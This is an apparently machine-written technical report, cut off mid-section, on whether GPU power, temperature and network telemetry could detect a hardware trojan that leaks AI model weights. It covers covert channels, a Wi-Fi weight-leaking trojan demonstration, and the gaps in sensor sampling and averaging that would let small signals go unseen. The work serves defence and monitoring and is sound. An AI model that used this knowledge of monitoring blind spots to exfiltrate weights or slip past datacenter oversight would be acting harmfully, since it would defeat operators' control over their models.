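# Whether GPU power, temperature and network telemetry could reveal a hardware trojan that leaks data

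## What would a leaking trojan have to do, and what would count as revealing it?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of accelerators at a time, in datacenters whose machines constantly and automatically report their power draw, temperature, error counts and network traffic. Engineers collect this data, called telemetry, mostly to keep the machines running. The accelerators also hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model for most purposes.

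A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during its design or manufacture. In principle, a trojan could copy weights or other data from an accelerator and send them to an outsider. Whether telemetry would reveal it depends on what the trojan has to do to get the data out, and on how much evidence an operator needs before attributing an odd reading to a trojan.

### Triggers and payloads

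Chip designers buy circuit blocks from other firms and send the finished design to an outside factory. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences for neural-network chips, links the growing risk of trojans to this lengthening supply chain.

A trojan usually has two parts, a trigger that responds to some rare event and a payload that then does the harm. The event might be an unusual input, a sequence of such inputs, or the same memory address being accessed many times in a row. The trigger helps the trojan escape detection in factory tests, which are unlikely to produce the event. Some trojans have no trigger and are always on, but Lee and colleagues call this rare, because ordinary testing would probably expose the effect.

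Payloads vary more. A trojan can drain a battery, rewire logic so that answers come out wrong, or leak information. Most of the accelerator trojans in the survey corrupt results, as does the one in *FINN-Tro* (2026), which is inserted while design software turns a neural network into a circuit. When a counter triggers it, it distorts the network's final scores. On a small test board, accuracy fell, speed stayed close to normal, and no data leaked. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists information extraction among the things that trojans in GPUs could do, but only as a possibility, not with a working example.

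Data leaks are generally harder for a defender to notice than wrong outputs. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. The customer can at least point to the wrong outputs if the program does its job badly, but there will generally be no sign if it leaks the data.

### Covert channels

The term "covert channel" also comes from Lampson's note, which defines it as a channel "not intended for information transfer at all". His example is a program that varies how hard it works the computer so that a second program on the same machine can read a message in the slowdowns. NIST, the US standards institute, adds in its glossary that the two ends cooperate. Here the trojan sends data to somebody who knows what to look for.

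That cooperation separates a covert channel from a side channel, which is unintentional leakage. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports on researchers who recovered the design of an AI model from the electromagnetic noise of the hardware running it. They used an antenna that fits in a backpack and planted no code. The chip's physics determines the strength of that noise, whereas an attacker who plants a trojan chooses how strong its signal is.

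*Trojan Side Channels* (Lin, Kasper and colleagues, 2009) notes that more leakage makes detection easier for everyone. Less leakage means slower sending, but Lampson had already observed that a suitable code will get a message through however small the program's effect on the system, provided the effect is not zero. So there is probably no signal strength below which a defender can declare a chip safe, only data rates too low for the theft to be useful.

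### Three activities that could leave a trace

First, the trojan's circuitry has to run. Even a trigger that has not yet fired needs a little power, and some factory tests look for this extra draw. The amounts are small, and Lee and colleagues note that many accelerator trojans have tiny footprints.

Then the trojan has to read the data. If it fetches weights from memory itself, it adds memory traffic, which uses energy. But a working accelerator reads its weights all the time, and a trojan that only copied values already in motion would use much less extra energy. How visible this step is therefore depends on the trojan's design, which the defender does not know.

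To leak data, a trojan has to change something outside the chip in a way that a receiver can measure. How long it has to keep sending depends on how much data it leaks. A cryptographic key is 128 or 256 bits long, while a neural network has millions or billions of numbers, so a trojan that leaks a whole model must either send fast or keep sending for a long time.

### Three routes out

A trojan can leak data by modulating a physical quantity, such as power draw or heat. Lin and colleagues built early trojans of this kind, which leaked encryption keys through a chip's power consumption. The receiver has to measure that quantity, which normally means getting close to the machine. But Lee and colleagues cite work in which attackers read a chip's power remotely, through a software interface meant for power monitoring. If a trojan's owner relied on such an interface, the defender's own records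 would contain the signal. It would be mixed with the chip's other activity, because thousands of arithmetic units run in parallel and a power sensor measures only their combined power.

A cruder method is to send extra traffic over the cables and switches that already connect accelerators to each other and to the outside world. This can be fast, but the extra bytes have to leave the protected network at some point, which network engineers call egress. A defender would look for more traffic than the known work requires.

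The trojan can also hide bits inside traffic that would be sent anyway, in which case there may be no extra traffic to detect. In Lampson's example, the owner of a program is entitled to a copy of the bill for its use, so the program can encode a message in the amounts. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the message to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures. Similarly, *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes a software trojan that collects the settings of an AI training run and hides them in the model's weights or outputs, which leave the machine in normal use.

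### A demonstration with real weights

The closest thing to a hardware trojan that leaks AI models comes from a group at Sorbonne University in Paris. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025), Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues built a trojan that hides neural network weights in Wi-Fi transmissions that a device is already making. They describe it as the first trojan designed specifically to leak AI models. It has no trigger and leaks the weights continuously, starting over each time it reaches the end.

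Each Wi-Fi frame, the unit in which Wi-Fi sends data, carries one stolen byte. A full-sized frame, together with the pauses and the acknowledgement that Wi-Fi requires, takes about 322 microseconds. That makes roughly 3,105 bytes a second, and the time for a whole model follows by division:

leak time = size of the model ÷ data rate = 21,932,128 bytes ÷ 3,105 bytes per second ≈ 1 hour 58 minutes

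This time is for the largest model in the study, an image classifier of about 22 megabytes. The smallest, at 61,470 bytes, would take 20 seconds. Barbaza and colleagues calculated these times from the standard Wi-Fi timings rather than measuring them. The times also depend on good reception. With a weaker signal, at about the minimum for reliable fast Wi-Fi, roughly 7 in every 10,000 stolen bits arrived wrong, and recovering all the models accurately took nine passes and a majority vote on each bit. Nine passes would take nearly 18 hours for the 22-megabyte model.

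The group put its design on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can rewire after manufacture. Adding the trojan raised the number of logic units in use from 35,751 to 36,104, or about 1%. The number of registers, the small cells that hold values between steps, fell by 99, which the group suspects was due to the design software's routine optimisations. The trojan was therefore small enough to be hidden by variation that the software itself introduces. The group saw no appreciable rise in power, and the device's legitimate partner received its messages with no more errors than before.

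These findings suggest that such a trojan would be hard to catch by its power draw, but they are weak evidence about datacenters. The accelerator did not fit on the test device, a small radio board, so the group left it out and supplied the weights from outside. The power result therefore covers the trojan's circuitry and the sending, but not reading weights from the memory of a working accelerator. It also lacks a figure in watts. A datacenter GPU draws hundreds of watts and sends its data over cables, so the trojan's power footprint on the radio board can't be used to predict its footprint on a GPU.

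The data rate needs the same caution. At 3,105 bytes a second, a one-terabyte model (a trillion weights at one byte each) would take about ten years to leak, while a 256-bit key would take a hundredth of a second. A faster carrier would shorten the ten years, as would many infected chips leaking different parts of the model, but the two times are so far apart that whether telemetry could reveal a leak depends on what is leaking.

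### Readings and alarms

Suppose a chip draws a steady 500 watts while running a job, and a trojan adds 20 watts for a tenth of a second, once every second. A meter with a sampling rate of 1 hertz takes one instantaneous reading per second. If its readings are not synchronized with the pulses, about one reading in ten shows 520 watts and the rest show 500. If they are synchronized, the meter records either every pulse or none.

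A different meter averages power over the whole second before it reports. Every reading includes the pulse, but only as a slight rise to 502 watts that doesn't show the pulse's shape.

On a real chip, that averaged reading can drift by a few watts for innocent reasons, so the operator has to decide where to set the alarm. An alarm set at 510 watts will usually miss the trojan, which is a missed detection. An alarm set at 501 watts will usually catch it, but will also go off on a clean chip whenever the reading drifts up a little, which is a false alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of clean readings that set off the alarm, and even a low rate can produce many false alarms. At one reading a second, a chip produces 86,400 readings a day. If one clean reading in a thousand sets off the alarm, a single clean chip produces about 86 false alarms a day, and ten thousand clean chips produce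 more than 860,000.

Faster sampling keeps more of the pulse's shape. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) compares NVML, NVIDIA's programming interface for reading GPU power, temperature and counters, with an external current probe that takes millions of readings a second. Earlier work had sampled NVML once a second. The probe measures only current, while NVML provides several measurements.

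False alarms are a practical problem even for detectors that work. *AI-Enabled Covert Channel Detection in RF Receiver Architectures* (Abdelazim, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2026), from the same Paris group, describes a small neural network trained to detect four types of Wi-Fi covert channel, including the type that leaked the weights. The network was right more than 97% of the time when reception was good enough for ordinary Wi-Fi, but with a poorer signal it wrongly attributed about a quarter of clean frames to a trojan. Abdelazim and colleagues argue that a false alarm matters less than a missed leak. That may be true for one radio, but it is harder to accept for an operator with ten thousand chips, because somebody has to investigate every alarm.

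Their detector also had raw samples of the signal that carried the stolen data and labelled training examples of each channel, both of which a datacenter operator might lack. Barbaza and colleagues warn that this kind of detector would be unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of channel.

### Anomaly, cause and proof

Even a correct alarm shows only that a reading is unusual. A new software version or a failing fan can also change a chip's power draw. To blame a trojan, the operator has to rule out such causes, usually by comparing the suspect chip with a golden reference, which is a chip or recorded trace known to be clean. According to Lee and colleagues, many power-based tests depend on a golden reference because it is hard to calculate accurately how much power a complex chip should draw.

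A buyer may have no golden reference, meaning a chip or design known to be free of trojans. In the scenario of Barbaza and colleagues, the attacker is the designer, the factory, or someone who has commissioned one of them, and the victim never sees the original design. If every copy of the chip carried the trojan, buying more copies and comparing them would not expose it. If only some did, a comparison could help, but Lin and colleagues name process variation, the small physical differences between chips of the same design, as the limit on this kind of check. Opening the chip and imaging its layers can reveal more, but this is slow and expensive, and it destroys the chip.

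Proving that data left is even harder. The operator would have to capture the transmission and decode it, or find the stolen data at the other end. Lin and colleagues designed their trojans so that only the person who built them could decode the output, so an operator could record the whole signal and see only noise. Proof of a leak could also turn up before any evidence of a trojan. Stolen weights found on someone else's server would prove a leak, but they wouldn't show that the hardware was responsible, because someone could have taken them with a stolen password.

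A chip can come under suspicion without such evidence. In August 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that China's cyberspace regulator had summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 accelerator. The concern was tracking and remote shut-off, not data theft. Nvidia denied the accusation in *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware*, but neither the accusation nor the denial is a measurement.

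For an operator, telemetry usefully reveals a trojan if it singles out an infected chip strongly enough to justify sending it to a laboratory, and seldom does the same to a clean one. This standard requires more than an odd reading but less than a decoded copy of the stolen data. An operator doesn't need proof of theft to pull one suspect GPU out of a rack, but doing so for every strange reading would take too many GPUs out of service.

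## What do power and temperature sensors record, and how often?

An operator can single out an infected chip from a datacenter's records only if the sensors leave some trace of it there. Datacenters usually meter power at the panel that feeds a group of racks, in each rack's power supplies, in the server and on the GPU itself. How much of a small signal reaches the log depends on the meter's update rate (how often it produces a new value), its averaging window (the length of time each value covers) and how often the operator saves a value. Engineers chose these settings to protect equipment and plan capacity, and a slow meter is usually good enough for those purposes.

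### The power reading on the GPU

NVIDIA's recent datacenter GPUs measure their own power with shunt resistors, which are small resistors in the path of the supply current. The voltage across the resistor gives the current, and current times supply voltage gives power. This measurement covers the whole board, including the memory and the circuits that regulate voltage. Software reads the measurement through NVML, or through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that uses NVML.

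NVIDIA documents little about how these readings are produced, so Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, worked it out by testing more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations. Each GPU ran a program that switched its power draw between high and low in a square wave. Where the group had physical access to the card, they also measured its power with an external meter 5,000 times a second for comparison.

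On the A100, a datacenter GPU from 2020, nvidia-smi produced a new power value about every 100 milliseconds, but each value appeared to cover only about 25 milliseconds of that interval. Researchers tested this by switching the GPU's power draw between a high and a low level, repeating the cycle about once per update. A value that averaged the full 100 milliseconds would always land halfway between the two levels, as it did on the RTX 3090, a gaming card. The A100's values drifted up and down between the levels, which showed that each one covered only part of the interval. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated readings with averaging windows of different lengths, and a 25-millisecond window best matched the real readings.

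An A100's power readings cover only 25 milliseconds of every 100, so the GPU can draw far more or far less power during the other 75 without affecting the record. The instantaneous reading on the H100, the next generation, has the same gap. The older V100 updates its reading every 20 milliseconds, but each reading covers only 10 milliseconds.

Users can't move the window, because the sensor starts its cycle when the machine boots. When a load repeated every 100 milliseconds, the errors in the group's energy estimates varied with the part of the load the window caught, with a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short delays between repetitions made the window fall on different parts of the load and cut the standard deviation to below 5%. An operator can't insert delays into a customer's job, but real jobs seldom repeat at exactly the sensor's pace. Over hours of readings, the window therefore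 probably lands on every part of the job, and the gaps between windows matter most for brief or rare events.

The H100 also has a slower default reading, which averages power over one second. After a sudden jump in power, this reading climbs in a straight line for a second before it reaches the new level. On some other cards, the averaging period of the default reading has changed with the driver, the software that connects the GPU to the operating system. It was one second before March 2023, 100 milliseconds in driver version 530, and then one second again. An operator who compared records from before and after such an update would see the readings fluctuate more or less, even though the chips had not changed.

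Yang and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the power readings. NVIDIA's documentation gives the error as within 5 watts, but they found that it was proportional to the power and in most cases within 5%, which is up to 35 watts on an H100 drawing 700 watts. The likely cause is manufacturing variation in the shunt resistors, which differs from card to card but stays the same for any one card. For a single GPU, a plot of reported power against true power was almost a straight line.

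The sensor is much better for comparing a chip with its own past than with another chip. Two clean H100s doing identical work could give readings tens of watts apart, which makes it harder for a defender to use a clean chip as a golden reference.

### Energy counters, Blackwell and AMD

Many datacenter GPUs also have an energy counter, a running total of the energy they have used. Two readings of the counter give the average power between them:

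average power = rise in the energy total ÷ time between the readings

If the energy counter rises by 70 joules in a tenth of a second, the GPU drew 700 watts on average. The user sets the averaging window by choosing when to read the counter. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) used this counter in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* to measure how much energy H100 and H200 GPUs use to answer requests, because the one-second power average is too slow to capture short bursts of work. They also polled the averaged power every 50 milliseconds, but used those smoothed readings only as a check.

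*Minibatch persistency* describes the counter as adding up energy in hardware, which would leave no gaps. On the A100 and H100, however, the counter may add up the same 25-millisecond samples that Yang and colleagues found, in which case it would have the same gaps as the power reading. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) also reports that datacenter GPUs have the counter, as did the server cards of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation at one university, while workstation and consumer cards don't. A query through nvidia-smi had wrongly indicated that the Blackwell cards lacked it, and the mistake was discovered only when the software queried NVML directly.

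Less is known about Blackwell's power readings. According to *On the energy efficiency of sparse matrix computations on multi-GPU clusters* (2025), NVML's documentation describes power readings as one-second averages on Ampere and newer GPUs, except the chip in the A100, which should include Blackwell among the GPUs that average. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) read the energy counters of two Blackwell server GPUs ten times a second, which shows that the counter works at that rate but not how the underlying sensor samples. Nobody seems to have published a test like Yang and colleagues' for the B200 or GB200, the Blackwell chips in the largest AI clusters, so it is unclear whether these chips' instantaneous readings have the 25% gap.

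AMD's accelerators have a faster counter. McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, ran a square-wave load on 512 MI250X GPUs in the Frontier supercomputer and 480 MI300A processors in a cluster at Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The energy counters on both produced a new total every millisecond. The direct power readings responded much more slowly because AMD smooths them using an undocumented method. After a jump from idle to full power, the MI250X reading took a few seconds to catch up and the MI300A reading took about half a second. Power calculated from the energy counter caught up within a few milliseconds.

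A sensor needs at least two readings per cycle to capture a regular variation, so a counter that updates 1,000 times a second can capture variation up to 500 hertz. But the software was reading 24 sensors on each server and couldn't always keep up. On the MI250X, it began to miss changes above roughly 250 hertz, where a full cycle takes about 4 milliseconds.

AMD's counters also combine several components into one total. The MI250X's total covers two separate processor dies, and the MI300A's covers its CPU cores, GPU cores and memory. A defender could see that the package used more energy than expected, but not which part of the package used it.

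### Polling and logging

Software can request readings far more often than the sensor produces them. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026), a study of how GPU loads affect power equipment, reports a sampling rate of 450 hertz with NVML, a common monitoring tool. But *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's sensor produces only about ten new values a second. At 450 requests a second, the software therefore gets each value about 45 times.

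Each value is also slightly out of date. McDaniel and colleagues describe three stages: the sensor takes a measurement, the driver publishes it, and a program reads it. The stages run on separate schedules, so the delay between measurement and reading varies. A defender trying to match a rise in power to a particular step of a computation has to allow for this. If the sensor updates every 100 milliseconds, the timing error can be longer than the step itself.

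Some monitoring tools also lose readings. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, attached a calibrated external meter to a server with four H100s and trained 500 small neural networks on one of the GPUs. Their program polled nvidia-smi ten times a second. A pass through the training data took 11.8 seconds on average, which should have given about 118 readings, but in 39% of the passes the program got ten or fewer. The power recorded for these passes was also falsely low. Across all passes, the nvidia-smi figures had a correlation of only 0.64 with the external meter. In a follow-up with 20 networks, reading NVML directly raised the correlation to 0.99, which showed that the fault was in nvidia-smi and not in the sensor.

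*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs can deliver faster power and activity readings, every 1 to 100 milliseconds, depending on how reliable the readings have to be. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA needed these readings for software that evens out the power swings of large training jobs. The reliable counters, at 100 milliseconds, were too slow to catch swings at 20 hertz, which would have required a response every 50 milliseconds. Monitoring every millisecond used a considerable number of CPU cores and a considerable share of the bandwidth between CPU and GPU. A company might accept that overhead to protect its power supply, but it is harder to justify for a permanent search for trojans that may not exist.

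Routine logs record readings far less often. For *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) collected one reading a minute for four weeks from 52 servers at RWTH Aachen University, each with four H100s. They calculated power from the energy counter, so each value is an average over the minute. The repeating 20-watt pulse from the earlier example would still raise that average by 2 watts, but a single pulse would raise it by only 0.03 watts (2 joules spread over 60 seconds).

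The same university team collected NVML's newer activity counters, which can be read at most once every 100 milliseconds. These counters record how busy different parts of the GPU are. One of them, the share of time the GPU's processor cores have work, had a correlation of 0.95 with power. A defender needs a measure like this to estimate how much power the known work should use.

Operators could record more information without logging more often. According to its manual, nvidia-smi reports the maximum and minimum of recent power samples as well as their average. Logging all three would preserve some trace of a short pulse if the pulse fell within the sensor's window.

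A separate meter can measure a GPU's power without relying on the GPU's own sensor. PowerSensor3, built by van der Vlugt and colleagues, sits between the power supply and a plug-in card and takes 20,000 readings a second, about 2,000 times the rate of NVIDIA's sensor. Its parts cost less than €100. Its worst-case error is about 4 to 5 watts on the 12-volt lines that supply most of a GPU's power, so its main advantage for a defender would be speed rather than accuracy.

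### Servers, racks and panels

A server usually contains a baseboard management controller, a separate computer that monitors and manages the machine. *Where Does the Energy Go?* took readings from this controller once a second, covering the power of the CPU, the memory, the fans and the whole system. Ji and colleagues list 1,000 hertz for theirs, but this is how often their software read the controller, which may well update its values less often. On the AMD machines that McDaniel and colleagues tested, server-level power counters refreshed every 100 milliseconds and were accurate to within 5% on Frontier and 1% on the newer cluster.

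A server-level reading also includes the power used by parts that have no sensor of their own. When Kocher and colleagues subtracted the CPU, memory and GPU readings from the total of their H100 server, 783 watts remained at idle and 941 watts during a stress test of the CPU and memory. This power goes to fans, power-supply losses, network cards and other components. The 158-watt difference is almost eight times the 20-watt pulse in the earlier example, so a small extra draw on one chip could easily go unnoticed in the part of the total that nobody measures separately.

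The most detailed account of rack-level metering is Meta's *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which describes a cluster of about 83,000 GB200 GPUs with 36 in each rack. A metering chip in the rack's power supply samples voltage and current and sends out a power value every 100 milliseconds. A second chip computes a one-second running average of these values, and the monitoring system saves that average every few seconds. If it saves one every three seconds, the log covers only a third of the running time.

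Meta compared these readings with those from two better instruments, an oscilloscope on the power input of a single rack and the meters in the panels that feed several racks. The power supplies' readings were consistently too high. Ardestani and colleagues suspect that the causes are the averaging method and deliberate caution, since a reading that is too low could let a rack draw more power than its circuit can carry. To correct for this, they use the 70th percentile of each minute's power supply readings, the value that 70% of the readings fall below. This value came closest to the panel meters' readings.

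The correction suits capacity planning but could hide a trojan. The 70th percentile does not depend on how high the top readings go, so a rise that affects fewer than three readings in ten barely changes it. A security team would need the original readings, but a company that cares mainly about capacity has little reason to keep them for long.

Rack meters sample slowly because circuit breakers take time to trip. One of Meta's panels can tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes and a 40% overload for about a minute before it trips. The system that turns down the GPUs when a circuit nears its limit records power every second and averages the readings over seven seconds so that it doesn't react to brief spikes. The averaging would also filter out a hidden signal made of brief spikes.

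Rack power distribution units and panel meters also cover this part of the chain. A rack power distribution unit supplies electricity to the equipment in a rack, and the one that Ji and colleagues used gave one reading a second. Panel meters are more accurate than Meta's power supplies, but each one covers several racks. One of Meta's panels has a capacity of 197.5 kilowatts and can feed about four GB200 racks.

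### What power equipment does to fast variation

Meters at the wall socket may not record very rapid changes in a GPU's power, because capacitors in the power supply store a little energy and release it when demand rises.

Ji and colleagues measured how power equipment alters rapid variations in GPU power, using a small test system with six GPUs in three workstations. They made the GPUs' power vary rapidly, measured the current at the server power supply, the distribution unit, and the uninterruptible power supply (which keeps machines running on batteries during an outage), and compared its frequencies with those under normal operation. The server power supply weakened high frequencies the most, but slightly strengthened frequencies below about 300 hertz. The distribution unit had little effect. The uninterruptible power supply weakened high frequencies further and strengthened some frequencies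 between 200 and 700 hertz.

The group also recorded the same variation with several monitoring tools. It was smoother at the server than at the GPU, and smoother still at the rack. Part of this smoothing is electrical, and part comes from the slower meters.

These are relative changes on a handful of workstations, and a rack of GB200s has different power supplies, so the general pattern likely applies to the rack but the exact frequencies probably don't. A rack meter is unlikely to show variation at thousands of hertz, however often it takes readings. Variation at a few hertz does get through the power supply, so if it is missing from the log, the meter's averaging or the rest of the rack's power draw has hidden it.

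### Two calculations

Suppose a trojan makes a GPU's power rise and fall slightly at a steady rate, a pattern known as a ripple. An average over a whole number of cycles removes the ripple completely, because the rises cancel the falls. If the window contains an incomplete cycle, a small part is left over. For a smooth ripple, that part is

share left = |sin(π × frequency × window)| ÷ (π × frequency × window)

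A one-second window contains ten and a half cycles of a 10.5 hertz ripple. The sine is then 1 and π × 10.5 × 1 is about 33, so the share left is 1/33, or about 3%. A 5-watt ripple shrinks to about 0.15 watts. A ripple at exactly 10 hertz would average out to zero.

The H100's instantaneous reading, with its 25-millisecond window, keeps 89% of the same ripple but makes it look slower. The ripple completes 1.05 cycles between readings, so each reading catches it slightly later in its cycle, and it takes 20 readings, or two seconds, to return to the same point. A 10.5-hertz ripple therefore appears in the log at 0.5 hertz, an effect known as aliasing. The defender could notice the variation but would get its frequency wrong. Aliasing also explains the drifting values that Yang and colleagues saw on the A100.

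An extra 5 watts on one GPU is about 0.01% of the 49.2 kilowatts Meta budgets for a GB200 rack, and about 0.0025% of the load on a fully loaded panel.

| Reading | New value every | Averaging window | Share left of a 10.5 Hz ripple | 5 W as a share of the load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI250X energy counter | 1 ms | 1 ms | almost 100% | 0.9% of 560 W |
| H100 instantaneous power | 100 ms | 25 ms | 89% | 0.7% of 700 W |
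| H100 default power | about 100 ms | 1 s | 3% | 0.7% of 700 W |
| GB200 rack power supply | 100 ms | 1 s | 3% | 0.01% of 49.2 kW |

Averaging smooths out variation in power draw but preserves a constant increase. If a trojan drew an extra 5 watts continuously, every average would include the full 5 watts, whether it covered a second or a minute. A slow meter on the GPU could therefore still be useful against a trojan that works for hours, as one leaking a large model probably would. A rack meter's averages would also include the 5 watts, but as a smaller share of the total, because it measures the whole rack.

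### Temperature as a slow record of power

Nearly all the power that a chip draws turns into heat, so its temperature is an indirect record of its power. Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, logged both on an NVIDIA L40S, a server GPU, at ten readings a second. At idle it drew 44.6 watts and its temperature was 29.8 °C. Under a sustained heavy load it drew 348.9 watts, and after about 120 seconds it settled at 66.0 °C. The steady effect of one watt is therefore

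(66.0 − 29.8) °C ÷ (348.9 − 44.6) W = 36.2 °C ÷ 304.3 W ≈ 0.12 °C per watt

A constant extra 5 watts would warm the chip by about 0.6 °C. But NVML gives temperature in whole degrees, and a one-degree rise takes about 8 extra watts.

A ripple has much less effect, because the chip and its heatsink don't have time to warm up before the power falls again. A rough estimate treats them as a single object that approaches its final temperature ever more slowly. Such an object covers 95% of the way in three time constants, so if it settles in 120 seconds, its time constant is about 40 seconds. The temperature ripple for each watt of power ripple is then

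0.12 °C ÷ √(1 + (2π × frequency × time constant)²)

At 0.1 hertz, or one cycle every ten seconds, 2π × 0.1 × 40 is about 25, so a one-watt swing in power changes the temperature by roughly 0.005 °C. A one-degree change would require a power swing of about 200 watts, which any power sensor would show far more clearly.

The real figure for fast ripples is probably somewhat higher, because the single-object estimate ignores that the silicon heats up faster than the heavy metal on top of it. The L40S also peaked near 70 °C before settling at 66 °C, which a single object with steady power and cooling would not do. Averaging many rounded readings can reveal a change of less than a degree if the true temperature is close to the point where the reading changes from 65 to 66, because a small rise then makes 66 appear more often.

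Temperature can reflect power use that the instantaneous power readings of an A100 or H100 miss. Those readings leave out 75% of running time, but a chip that kept drawing extra power in those gaps would still get warmer.

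## How much do power and temperature vary when nothing is wrong?

The extra 5 or 20 watts in the earlier examples would have to stand out against normal changes of several hundred watts. An H100 draws about 100 watts when idle, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), and 700 watts at its thermal design power (TDP), the power that the chip and its cooling can sustain. Training a large model can move the chip's power draw across most of this range and back every few seconds.

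Much of this variation comes from work the operator has scheduled, so a monitor could predict it and subtract it from the measurements. What remains is called the residual. A trojan has to hide in the residual, so large swings do little to conceal it if the operator can explain them.

### Training

Training a model takes many iterations, and in a large job thousands of GPUs go through each one together. Each GPU runs its share of the training data through the model, then works backwards to calculate gradients, the adjustments each weight needs. This keeps the arithmetic units busy and power near TDP.

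The GPUs then add up their gradients in a collective operation, a data exchange among many GPUs. No GPU can start the next iteration until the exchange ends, so the arithmetic units wait and power falls towards idle. Software can do part of the exchange during the computation, but Choukse and colleagues note that most jobs still have a significant wait. Power also falls when the job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model to restart from after a failure. Uptime Intelligence's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes checkpoint dips that last tens of seconds.

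*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power can fall by about 80% within milliseconds. It estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating. Choukse and colleagues analysed the power of a large training job on H100 racks and found that most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one swing every five seconds to three swings a second. The deepest dips came about every 22 seconds.

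A swing with sharp edges also produces variation at higher frequencies. Suppose a GPU alternates between 100 and 700 watts once a second and spends 80% of the time at the higher level. This square wave is equivalent to a sum of smooth ripples at 1 hertz, 2 hertz, 3 hertz and so on. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, give the formula for their sizes:

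size of the nth ripple = (2 × swing ÷ nπ) × |sin(nπ × share of time at the higher level)|

The power ripple is about 225 watts at 1 hertz and about 20 watts at 11 hertz, even though nothing in the job happens 11 times a second.

Normal work can make power fluctuate quickly. Krajacic and colleagues report fluctuations of 5 to 30 hertz within the high-power phase, in addition to the slower swings between computing and communicating.

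Jain, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *PACER*, measured power over still shorter intervals, reading an AMD MI300X every millisecond. AI software runs on a GPU as a series of small programs called kernels, many of which finish in less than a millisecond. The chip's power controller adjusts voltage and clock speed only every one or two milliseconds. When a heavy kernel follows a light one, it starts at a clock speed that suited the light one, and power overshoots the 750-watt TDP. In AI workloads, about 80% of these peaks stayed within 1.2 times TDP, while fewer than 1% reached the maximum of 1.7 times, or about 1,275 watts.

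The same power looked steady when averaged over 50 milliseconds. Choukse and colleagues describe such peaks as normal for datacenter GPUs, which may exceed TDP for about 50 milliseconds as long as their average over a full second stays within it. A brief reading above TDP is therefore no reason to suspect a trojan.

The pattern of the swings also depends on how engineers set up the job. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded GPU power every 100 milliseconds during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The GPUs' power rose and fell together when each held a full copy of the model, but peaked in turn when each held different layers. Larger batches of data made iterations longer and generally raised the power. A monitor trained on one job's pattern could easily flag a new configuration as a fault.

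Even within a single job, the time per iteration drifts. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, list several causes from earlier studies. Every iteration waits for the slowest GPU, so one slow component delays all the GPUs. Overheating and congested network links can cut a job's speed by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours, and temperature changes over a day shift its speed by another 1–2%. Kimpson and colleagues tested their method only on simulated power traces, but the earlier studies observed these causes on real clusters.

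### Inference

Inference means using a trained model to answer requests. The GPU first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). A token is a word or part of a word. Prefill is limited mainly by how fast the GPU can do arithmetic, and decode by how fast it can read its memory.

*From Servers to Sites* (2026) puts power at 80–90% of TDP during prefill and 40–60% during decode. On an NVIDIA A800, *AIMeter* (2025) measured peak power nearly 90 watts higher in prefill than in decode. But the gap depends on how many requests the GPU handles together in a batch. In *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026), decode power rose with batch size to about 95% of TDP.

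Inference has no fixed rhythm like that of training, because users decide when requests arrive and the serving software adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones at every step. Wang and colleagues, who also recorded 405 inference runs, found that the timing of requests affected the power trace more than any other factor. When requests were sparse or came in bursts, the GPUs fell idle in between, which widened the range of a server's total GPU power from about 20 watts to about 1,100 watts.

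Uptime Intelligence nevertheless reports that inference doesn't create the electrical patterns across a whole facility that training does. Both findings can be right because servers receive their bursts at different times. If 100 servers each fluctuate independently by 300 watts, their total fluctuates by about 300 × √100 watts, or 3 kilowatts. If they fluctuated in step, as in training, the total would fluctuate by 30 kilowatts. Power measured at a panel is therefore steadier during inference than during training, but a sensor on a single GPU still records every burst.

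### Chips of the same model

Two GPUs of the same model can behave differently under identical work. *ClusterBench* (2026) explains that small manufacturing differences change how much current a chip leaks and how fast its clock can run.

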